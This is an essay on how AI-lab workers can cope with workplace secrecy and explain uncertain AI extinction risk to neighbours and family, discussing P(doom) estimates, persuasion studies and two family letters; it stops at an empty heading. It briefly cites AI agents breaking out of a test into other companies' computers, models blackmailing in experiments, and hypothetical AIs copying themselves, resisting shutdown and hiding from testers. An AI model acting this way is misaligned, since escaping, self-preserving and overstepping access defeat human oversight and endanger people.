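The best-supported remedy is to confide in someone. In *Confiding Secrets and Well-Being* (2019), Slepian and Moulton-Tetlock studied more than 800 people with over 10,000 secrets. People who had confided a secret still hid it from everyone else just as often, but they felt better able to cope and thought about it less. People prefer confidants who are compassionate and will push them to act. Confiding can backfire if the listener reacts very badly, though this is rare.

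A company can let employees confide in someone by giving each of them a written list of people with whom she may discuss a project, as Conjecture did for its secret projects. The list should include someone outside her chain of command. The evidence for such lists is indirect, because the people in the studies mostly chose their own confidants and may have chosen well. A colleague's husband would be a poor choice, because keeping someone else's secret can be a burden. Slepian and Greenaway (2018), in *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, found that a confidant feels more burdened when the secret involves people she knows, since she then has to hide it more often.

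Counselling can help with brooding even if the employee never describes the project. If she needs to describe it, the company has to permit this in writing. The counsellor should not report to the employee's manager or to the security department. In the discussion of MIRI, one person who had done classified work for an American company believed that its security office would report any mental health problem to the military, which might then withdraw the employee's clearance. This person admitted that this could be wrong, because no close colleague had tested it. But employees who believe it will hide their problems whether or not it is true. The case for counselling people with workplace secrets rests mainly on the studies of confiding, so good trials would be useful.

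Some evidence directly supports peer groups. Among the federal employees with secrets, those who were more socially engaged at work reported less stress, but there was no such link among employees without secrets. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and relaxed people may simply be more sociable. Halevy recommends that companies set aside time for people who share a secret to be together (Harrison, 2024, *Maintaining company confidentiality simultaneously hurts and helps workers' well-being*). Group members who all work on the same project can comfort one another but may share the same blind spot, so the group should include someone from another team who has permission to hear the details.

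Halevy also suggests that managers talk more about the value of keeping secrets and less about the punishment for revealing them. This could help an employee guarding a customer's medical records, but it would be a bad way to treat one who thinks the company is hiding a danger, because she needs someone to look into her concern. Slepian's review similarly argues that telling yourself a selfish personal secret protects others is a delusion and not a way of coping.

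An employee can usually tell her partner that a secret exists without revealing it. She might say, "Something at work is worrying me and I can't tell you what it is. It isn't about us, and I expect to know more by March." Robert Marshak told his wife that there was a secret but gave her no reason or end date, and telling her did little to settle her. Slepian told Columbia Business School that people respond better to secrecy when they understand the reasons for it. He was talking about managers and their staff, but the same is probably true of couples. In classified work or on a very secret project, even the existence of the secret may be confidential.

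Finally, a company can put a time limit on each secret, after which the restriction lapses unless someone renews it and gives a reason. None of these studies tested time limits, but Slepian, Anicich and Halevy compared employees' current secrets with former ones. Former secrets made people feel slightly less isolated than current ones but were about as stressful. A time limit might therefore help an employee talk to her friends again, though she might still worry. It would also make managers check whether a secret is still worth keeping.

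### Signs that secrecy is doing harm

A secret-keeper who is struggling may not look withdrawn. When Tausczik, Chung and Pennebaker analysed the e-mails of 61 adults who had begun keeping a major secret, they found that these people wrote to others more often than before, presumably to keep watch on what was happening around them. An employee, her partner or a friend can look for other signs:

- The secret keeps coming to mind during unrelated tasks, and her mood stays low afterwards.
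- She replays ordinary conversations to check whether she gave something away.
- She can't name anyone who is allowed to tell her that her fear is exaggerated, or that it is justified.
- Her partner has stopped asking about work, or has started guessing.
- She avoids a doctor or counsellor because she is afraid of losing access to her project.

In an organisation, the signs are easier for managers to miss:

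- Two teams discover that they have been working on the same problem, or that one has undone the other's safeguard.
- Staff learn about their own company's accidents from the news.
- Nobody can explain why a restriction exists or when it will end.
- People take safety concerns to friends at other companies because they don't know whom they may ask at their own.

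## How to explain a serious and uncertain risk to a non-expert

Suppose the tester has seen a lawyer and knows what she may say. Her neighbour, a plumber, asks over the fence whether AI is really going to kill everyone. An honest answer has seven parts, and she can give all of them using only public facts and her own opinion:

1. What could happen. "AI could get much cleverer than people, escape our control and kill everyone."
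2. By what path. "For example, it might copy itself onto other computers, design a virus and trick someone into making it."
3. How likely it is. "I'd say about one in ten over the next ten years. Some people who know the field say less than one in a hundred, and some say more than half."
4. On what evidence. "In July some AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers, and nobody has a proven way to control much stronger ones. But my number is a judgment. There's nothing to count."
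5. Who disagrees, and why. "Plenty of good researchers think AI will stay a tool that we can switch off."
6. What would change her mind. "If much stronger agents worked for two years without a break-in like that, I'd cut my number a lot."
7. What the listener can do. "You could ask the people who want your vote whether they'd make companies report these accidents."

She can say all this in about a minute. News reports often reduce a warning to an event and a number, leaving out most of what a listener needs to judge it.

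### The event and the path

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that people who talk about AI "doom" may mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses or that humans lose control of society. The plumber might survive the last of these, so the tester should tell him which one she means.

Experts mostly worry about two paths to catastrophe, according to Scribner. People could use very powerful AI to make weapons, or they could lose control of the AI. An uncontrolled AI might copy itself, resist attempts to shut it down and attack power grids or hospitals. It might also help build stronger versions of itself faster than anyone could check them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, told the BBC that AI could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking to people (International Business Times, *Five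 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

A detailed story helps a listener understand the danger, but it can also mislead him. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, though the detailed story can't be more likely. Suppose an AI has to escape, spread, stay hidden, design a virus and get someone to release it, and each step has a 60% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of the whole story is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But showing that one story is unlikely doesn't rule out the danger, because there may be many others. The tester should offer her story as an example and say that she doesn't expect events to follow it exactly.

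### What insiders' estimates measure

Insiders have given many different figures for the chance of catastrophe. The best known is Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", which CBS News quotes in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a similar figure in a video reported by The Standard. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a former Google engineer, is much more pessimistic in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, gave a figure between theirs and Soares's, but the source is a celebrity news site, RadarOnline, in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

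| Who | Stated chance | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | CBS News |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated | The Standard |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Scribner |
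| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10% to 20% | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a few weeks later | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | RadarOnline |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | More than 50% | Humans are gone | Within ten years | Business Today |
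| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Scribner |

These people are answering different questions. Hubinger and Nanda both put the risk at roughly 10%, but Nanda gave no deadline. If he meant by 2100, and the risk were the same every year, it would be only about 1.4% in the first decade. If Hubinger's 10% for the first decade continued at the same rate, the risk would reach about 54% by 2100. The catastrophe Amodei describes might leave most people alive.

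The same people can give risk estimates that differ several times over, depending on which event they are asked about. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study of 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, but the chance that it kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1%, more than five times as high.

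Estimates also depend on what the forecaster expects governments to do. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* on a December 2024 survey in which the middle half of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%. One of his readers points out that some of the optimists are probably assuming that governments will restrict AI. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low numbers as a reason not to restrict it.

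### Rewriting "more than 10% within a decade"

Even professional writers have misreported Hubinger's figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times makes the same mistake. They may have confused his post with one by Jacob Coxon, who had just written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years Hubinger gave, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be about 4%, so the mistake more than doubles his claim.

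The tester could restate the figure as a frequency, which many people find easier to picture than a percentage:

"Imagine 100 worlds, each in the same position as ours in September 2026. Evan Hubinger thinks that by September 2036, AI will have killed everyone in more than ten of them."

She then has to explain where the number comes from. An insurer who says that 10 in 100 drivers will have an accident has counted drivers, but Hubinger has no past cases to count. He says he is worried because Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people) and is not clearly on track to have one. The figure is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he later said that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

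"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit, so someone who puts the probability at 11% and someone who puts it at 60% could both say it. Hubinger did not specify in his post whether he was assuming companies carry on as they are.

### Whether the numbers rest on any knowledge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that listeners should give no authority to estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. The notes to an interview with Kapoor on the Tech Policy Podcast put it as "your guess is as good as anyone's". *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. She can count similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn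 from either whether anyone can build superintelligence or control it. She can work from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Otherwise she has only her own judgment, which a sceptic has no reason to share.

The best reply is to admit that nobody has a tested method and explain that a number is a clear way to state an opinion. Words can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

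Stating probabilities also shows over time who predicts AI progress well, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. People can score forecasts of smaller disasters this way, though not forecasts of extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI causing disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 5% by 2050. If AI causes the smaller disasters more often than they predicted, that will be a reason to raise the estimates for the larger ones too.

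Refusing to give a number has the same problem, because a government that does nothing about AI is treating the risk as small, with no better evidence than Hubinger has. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments also do nothing about alien invasions, and that a state needs reasons its citizens can examine before it imposes burdens on them. They object only to using the forecasts in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

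Their objection works against anyone who presents "10%" as a sufficient reason to pass a law. It doesn't show that the risk is small, and it doesn't weaken the reasons behind the number, such as break-ins by AI agents or the lack of a plan for superintelligence, which legislators can examine for themselves.

An insider has to be especially careful because of her job. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when most non-technical people hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title, they assume it is an expert estimate. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. A tester who knows how models behave when nothing suggests they are being watched may know no more than her listener about how hard it is to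 manufacture a virus, and she should say so.

Someone explaining a risk might worry that people will stop listening if she admits how uncertain it is. In a 2020 paper, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar worry in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People who read that a figure was uncertain trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures were measurements, such as unemployment, so the result may not apply to forecasts of extinction. Still, "somewhere between 2% and 30%" is probably better than "it's very uncertain".

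People can misjudge the size of a risk when it is described only in words. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely". Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

Experts can explain a risk without giving a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends that policymakers ask experts for more than a probability. Similarly, a tester explaining the risk to a plumber could say which facts worry her most and leave out the number.

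### Who disagrees, and what would change her mind

Experts who disagree about the danger often disagree about what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of AI and found two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that anyone could turn them off. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves. Overall, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some experts must have held both views.

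The less worried experts also knew less about safety research. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but people who think a danger is remote also have less reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

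A sceptic may know the arguments well and still reject them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually pass humans in the same sense. The tester can explain this disagreement to the plumber without technical terms. If a very clever machine would still need years of laboratory work to do anything dangerous, people would have more time to notice and stop it.

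She should also say what would change her mind. Tetlock's method is to tie a forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that this is not entirely satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. She can instead pick an earlier sign, such as whether stronger agents keep breaking into computers over the next two years. Two years without a detected break-in would be weaker evidence if the agents had also become better at hiding, so she might add the condition that outside testers have tried hard to catch them. If nothing that could happen before the disaster would lower her estimate, she should tell the plumber that too.

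### What an hour of persuasion did to an audience

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the survey answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event.

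Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The median overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

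The change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Their initial estimates were no lower than the others', so they weren't simply catching up.

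The study has serious weaknesses. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, though the survey was anonymous. They rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, when hearing many new arguments might have made them think they had known little. The expert result comes from two people. Soares, who was trying to persuade the audience, co-wrote the paper.

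Even so, the pattern matters for anyone who wants the public to decide whether to accept a risk, because the people least able to check Soares's arguments changed their views the most and gained the most confidence. Soares is also near the pessimistic end of the insiders' range, and a newcomer who hears only him can't tell that. A talk by LeCun might have changed the same newcomers' views just as much in the other direction, though nobody has tested this. A speaker who wants informed consent should therefore give newcomers the best argument against her own view and name someone who holds it, even if this makes her less persuasive.

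Experts may be much harder to persuade. Field had participants read one of four short texts, including a dramatic forecast of near-term superintelligence and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views.

### Describing AI in human terms

Critics often warn that phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the AI wants" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Each person read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or more mechanical language. For instance, some participants read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them".

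The choice of language made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 opinions, on topics like responsibility for harm, job losses and the value of safety tests. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 opinions and was inconclusive on the other. They tested people only once, right after reading, so years of such language might still have an effect.

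A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton's resignation from Google, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which models used blackmail. On five-point scales, these readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both averages rose slightly among readers of the other packets, so the drop probably came from the Doomsday packet and not from taking the survey twice.

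The packet did not reliably change how much people worried about losing control of AI, even though this was one of its main subjects. This may be because the researchers asked about different statements before and after. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. The packet may have raised people's worry, but Hou and colleagues did not test this difference between the groups.

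The tester can probably say "the model tried to hide it" without misleading the plumber much. She should be more careful about which incidents she describes than about this kind of wording.

### Bluntness and moderation

Some people who fear extinction talk about milder dangers because they expect these to sound more reasonable. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says he thinks this is a mistake. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

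Soares also argues that mild proposals can look suspicious. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of its drafters thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thinks politicians took it for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors, since people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

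His other evidence is the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Praise from people who agreed to read the book also doesn't show how a sceptical stranger would react.

Several people who replied to Soares's post wanted a more moderate approach. One agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but didn't believe that everyone would die, and suggested that people state whatever position they can defend with confidence. Another thought speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, because the listener may wonder whether they think he's an idiot, and loses an easy opening to ask why they believe it. A third warned against arguing that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention, because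 people often hear such arguments and have learned to ignore them. Soares agreed, since he doesn't think the chance is tiny.

Soares is right about content: if the tester believes that AI may kill everyone, she should say so, and not talk about Iran because it sounds more respectable. But the critics are right about tone, so she should present it as her own belief, mention that well-informed people reject it, and leave the plumber room to say that it sounds mad. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should say 10%, and not sound as certain as the title of Soares's book.

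### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The plumber might reply that AI is already doing damage, for example by helping fraudsters or putting people out of work, and that extinction is a distraction. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make this argument carefully in *AI and the falling sky*. They compare warnings of extinction to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head and the hare starts a stampede by announcing the end of the world. They argue that extinction makes headlines and so draws attention away from immediate harms, especially to disadvantaged groups. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders dominate public debate about the ethics of their own products. They still want people to consider extinction, but alongside the other problems.

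Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of this charge that concerns public opinion in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

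This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry, at least in the short term. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures can pass only a limited number of bills, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. Experiments on individual readers can't detect that effect.

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and harm AI safety. They also describe how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year, but even after COVID governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Governments were neglecting pandemic preparation long before extinction by AI became front-page news, so other dangers can go unaddressed even when AI isn't distracting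 from them.

The tester can often avoid the conflict by supporting measures that address both kinds of harm. For example, a law that makes companies report accidents would reveal both a fraud made easier by AI and an agent's escape from a test.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Frightening people changes their minds a little. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of fear appeals, which are messages that warn people of harm if they don't act. The studies covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, people who got a frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than people who got a neutral message or none. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time. The researchers found no conditions in which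 fear appeals reliably backfired.

The messages had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when they didn't. Most of the studies were about health, where a smoker, for example, can protect himself by quitting. The plumber can't protect himself from superintelligence in that way, so a warning about AI may have an effect closer to 0.21.

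The tester shouldn't invent a remedy to make her warning more effective. She can tell him that one voter's letter will probably change nothing but that thousands might, and name a particular bill or a question to ask a candidate. She can also tell him that it isn't worth giving up the chatbot he uses for invoices, since one cancelled subscription won't slow anyone down. If he asks whether he should be frightened tonight, she can tell him that Hubinger said the risk from today's models is low.

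## Telling partners, family and friends

The plumber who asked a question can forget the answer by supper, but the tester's beliefs affect her partner's life even if he never asks about them. If she resigns, they may have to move. If she doesn't want a child because she expects a catastrophe, they won't have one together.

### What she owes the people close to her

Philosophers use the term "special duties" for what a person owes to particular people because of her relationship with them, on top of what she owes to everyone. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that valuing a relationship involves accepting such duties. Someone who says she values a friend but sees no more reason to help him than to help a stranger doesn't value the friendship.

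An AI worker owes her partner at least the truth about her own life. He can see that she isn't sleeping, and if she tells him she's fine, he may conclude that the problem is their relationship.

When an AI worker and her partner decide something together, she owes him her reasons. If she wants to leave the city, spend their savings and put off having a baby, but gives him false reasons, he may agree to a plan he doesn't understand. Her mother and her friends have a weaker claim to her reasons, because they share fewer decisions with her. A younger brother choosing what to study may still want to hear what she expects to happen to jobs.

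It is harder for an AI worker to protect her family from AI than from a storm. If she knew a storm was coming, she would ring her mother before ringing a stranger, and her mother could drive inland. No one can escape human extinction that way, so a family can prepare only for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts the banks for a week.

Warning only her own family may also seem unfair. Scheffler discusses a general form of this complaint, the "distributive objection", which holds that special duties give extra help to people who already benefit from a relationship, and so leave outsiders worse off by comparison. But warning her mother doesn't use up anything a stranger could have had, as giving her mother money would. A warning becomes unfair if its value depends on other people not having it, as with a tip to sell shares before bad news. It is also unfair if she reassures strangers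 while telling her sister to be afraid. She can avoid most of the problem by telling her family only what she would also tell a neighbour who asked about the danger.

### The right not to know

Huntington's disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age, and has no cure. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show whether they have, but many people at risk would rather not know, and in most countries fewer than a quarter take the test.

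The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 protects that choice in medicine. It entitles people to any information that doctors hold about their health, and also requires doctors to respect a wish not to know it. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defended the right not to know as a form of autonomy in *The right not to know* (2004). On his account, patients have to claim the right, so doctors can't assume that they would rather not know, and the right gives way when silence could seriously harm someone else. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued in 2001 that a person who refuses facts about her own future gives up control of her life, so the refusal can't be defended as autonomy.

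The tester doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a relative who declines to listen can change his mind later and read about the risks in a newspaper. She also has less to tell him than a geneticist would, since her judgment is uncertain and concerns everyone, while a Huntington's test gives one person a nearly certain answer. If her father says he'd rather not hear it, he loses little, and she should respect that.

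Asking people whether they want to hear bad news can itself reveal it. Someone who is asked "Do you want to know how likely we are to die?" has already learned most of the news. Genetics clinics deal with this by counselling people before the test, when nobody knows the result. An AI worker could similarly ask, before anything has happened, "If I ever got really worried about AI, would you want me to tell you?"

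The right is weakest when the listener is about to make a decision that depends on the information. In 2009 doctors in London diagnosed a man with Huntington's disease while his daughter was pregnant. He refused to let them tell her, partly because he feared she would have an abortion. She found out after the birth and later learned that she had inherited the disease. She sued, and in *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020) the High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality. She lost because the judge found that they had not breached that duty. The tester's partner can therefore ask her not to tell him her percentages, but if they are the reason she no longer wants children, he needs to know that.

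Telling people also passes some of the fear on to them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home after taking her children to elementary school when she read insiders' warnings of human extinction on her phone. She stopped abruptly in the street. Those warnings came from strangers. Someone who hears the same thing from her sister may find it much harder to put out of her mind, and may also start worrying about her sister.

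### Two letters home

George Rosenfeld spent Passover in 2026 with his family and found it hard to have normal conversations without mentioning how much he thought their lives could change. He is deputy director for global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, and had worked on AI for two years. He wrote his family and friends a letter, which his employer published about six weeks later.

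In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld warns near the start that he holds a minority view that most economists and policymakers do not take seriously. He says he was sceptical for a long time and changed his mind because AI kept progressing faster than his cautious predictions. He also admits that he doesn't yet find AI very useful for his work.

His evidence is mostly about the speed of AI progress. He cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently perhaps every four. A footnote lists the measure's weaknesses: the tasks are mostly programming, long ones are expensive to create, and high scores have not yet changed the world much. He adds that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $9 billion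 in two years, and grants that the industry's huge investment could be a bubble. By the time Coefficient Giving published the letter, the reported revenue had reached $45 billion.

Rosenfeld gives less evidence for the danger. He describes engineered pandemics, a small group seizing power with AI, and AI escaping human control, but mostly links to the arguments instead of making them. He guesses that humanity will "more likely than not" avoid the worst outcomes. A worried relative could take that to mean a 5% risk or a 45% risk, and might make quite different decisions depending on which.

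Rosenfeld's letter is kind to its readers. He describes the diseases AI might cure and admits that slowing down would have victims too. He tells anyone who feels overwhelmed that he still gets waves of stress after several years. He suggests that readers learn more, form their own views and perhaps contact a politician. He lists films, podcasts and books, and marks the ones he thinks go too far, such as Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which he calls over-confident. The letter has little practical advice for readers who don't want to change career or listen to a podcast.

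Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, published a much more alarming letter, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", at Thanksgiving 2026. He wrote that this was the first Thanksgiving when he wasn't sure his loved ones would live to see the next. He estimated a 5–20% chance that they would miss the holidays at the end of 2027. According to the Hindi news report *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027!* (Kumar, 2026), he also warned that humans may go extinct or lose power to machines before the end of 2030 unless the world slows AI development.

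Jurkovic points out that AI systems hacked several companies in 2026, which relatives can check. The damage was mostly financial, but he fears deaths in 2027. Kumar lists three ways this could happen: an AI escapes control and breaks into vital infrastructure, people use AI to make biological weapons, or leaders hand too much authority to machines. The hacking best supports the first. It is much weaker evidence that deaths could come as early as 2027, because that depends on how fast AI improves.

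His two forecasts are consistent if they cover the same event. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) puts the later risk at 50% in its headline. If the risk were constant and reached 50% by the end of 2030, it would be about 17% by the end of 2027, which is within his range. But the forecasts may cover different events, since a blackout could also make a family miss the holidays.

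If the whole family sits down to dinner in December 2027, they will have surprisingly little evidence that Jurkovic was wrong, though they might conclude it. Suppose a cousin today thinks it equally likely that the chance of missing those holidays is 20% or 0.1%. After a safe year, her credence in the 20% figure should fall from 50% only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.999), or about 44%. If the higher figure were 5% instead, her credence in it should fall to just under 49%.

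The most useful and most modest part of the letter is Jurkovic's request that his family store two weeks of food and water and keep some cash in case online banking fails. These supplies wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence trying to kill them, but they would help in a storm even if he is wrong about AI. The American Red Cross already recommends keeping two weeks of supplies at home for ordinary emergencies, and in 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep about €70 in cash for each adult. Water is the most awkward item to store, since a family of four needs 56 gallons at the usual allowance of a gallon per person per day.

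This advice also protects him from journalists' complaint that Jacob Coxon, in an earlier warning, had not explained what people should do (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*). Besides the supplies, Jurkovic asks people to discuss the risks with friends and family and to press politicians for international rules.

His opening line is accurate but sounds more pessimistic than his numbers. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5–20% is unsure of reaching the next Thanksgiving but still expects to. A relative who reads only the opening line may think the odds are close to even.

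The press then made the letter more frightening. Kumar misreported a 5–20% chance that the family would miss the holidays as 5–20% of people not being safe to celebrate them. Deccan Chronicle's headline left out the condition that nobody slows development. Other coverage gave only the top of the range. Jurkovic's relatives could ring him to ask what he meant, but most of his readers could not, which is a good reason to send a family letter to the family first.

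Rosenfeld's letter drew a quieter response. One reader admitted to recently ruining Greek Easter in the same way, and another offered to bet up to $10,000 against rapid change. His letter is the better model for telling relatives how many people disagree, while Jurkovic's is better for telling them how worried the writer is and what supplies to keep at home. A good first letter could do both on one page.

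### Borrowing from doctors

Doctors have had to tell people frightening things for much longer than AI researchers have. In 2000 Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published SPIKES, a protocol for giving bad news to people with cancer. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotions, and strategy and summary. Adapted for AI, the steps are:

1. Choose the moment. Find somewhere private, with an hour free and no children within earshot. Bedtime, a wedding and the drive to the airport are all poor choices.
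2. Ask what the listener already knows. "What have you made of the news about AI?" He may have read more than she expects, or may think the danger is a chatbot that gives bad advice.
3. Ask how much he wants to hear. He can have the short version, all of it, or none for now.
4. Give a word of warning, then say the main thing in two or three plain sentences, including how likely it is and that many experts disagree.
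5. Stop. Wait for him to speak, and respond to what he feels before answering what he asks. "You look shocked" is usually better than another statistic.
6. Agree what happens next, even if that is only when to talk about it again.

Nervous people tend to skip from the fourth step to the sixth, because silence is uncomfortable and they have prepared a lot of facts. Baile and colleagues advise doctors to give information in small pieces and check that the patient has understood each one. Trials suggest that observers rate doctors as better at breaking bad news after training. There is much less evidence that the training reduces patients' distress, and nobody has tested the method on news about AI.

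It also fits AI imperfectly. A doctor can show a scan that another doctor would probably read the same way, but the tester has an opinion that a colleague may reject, so she has to leave her listener free to reject it too. Unlike most oncologists, she is talking about her own death as well as her listener's, and she may need comfort as much as he does. If so, she should ask for it openly: "I don't need you to agree with me. I'd just like some company."

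### A bad lunch and a better phone call

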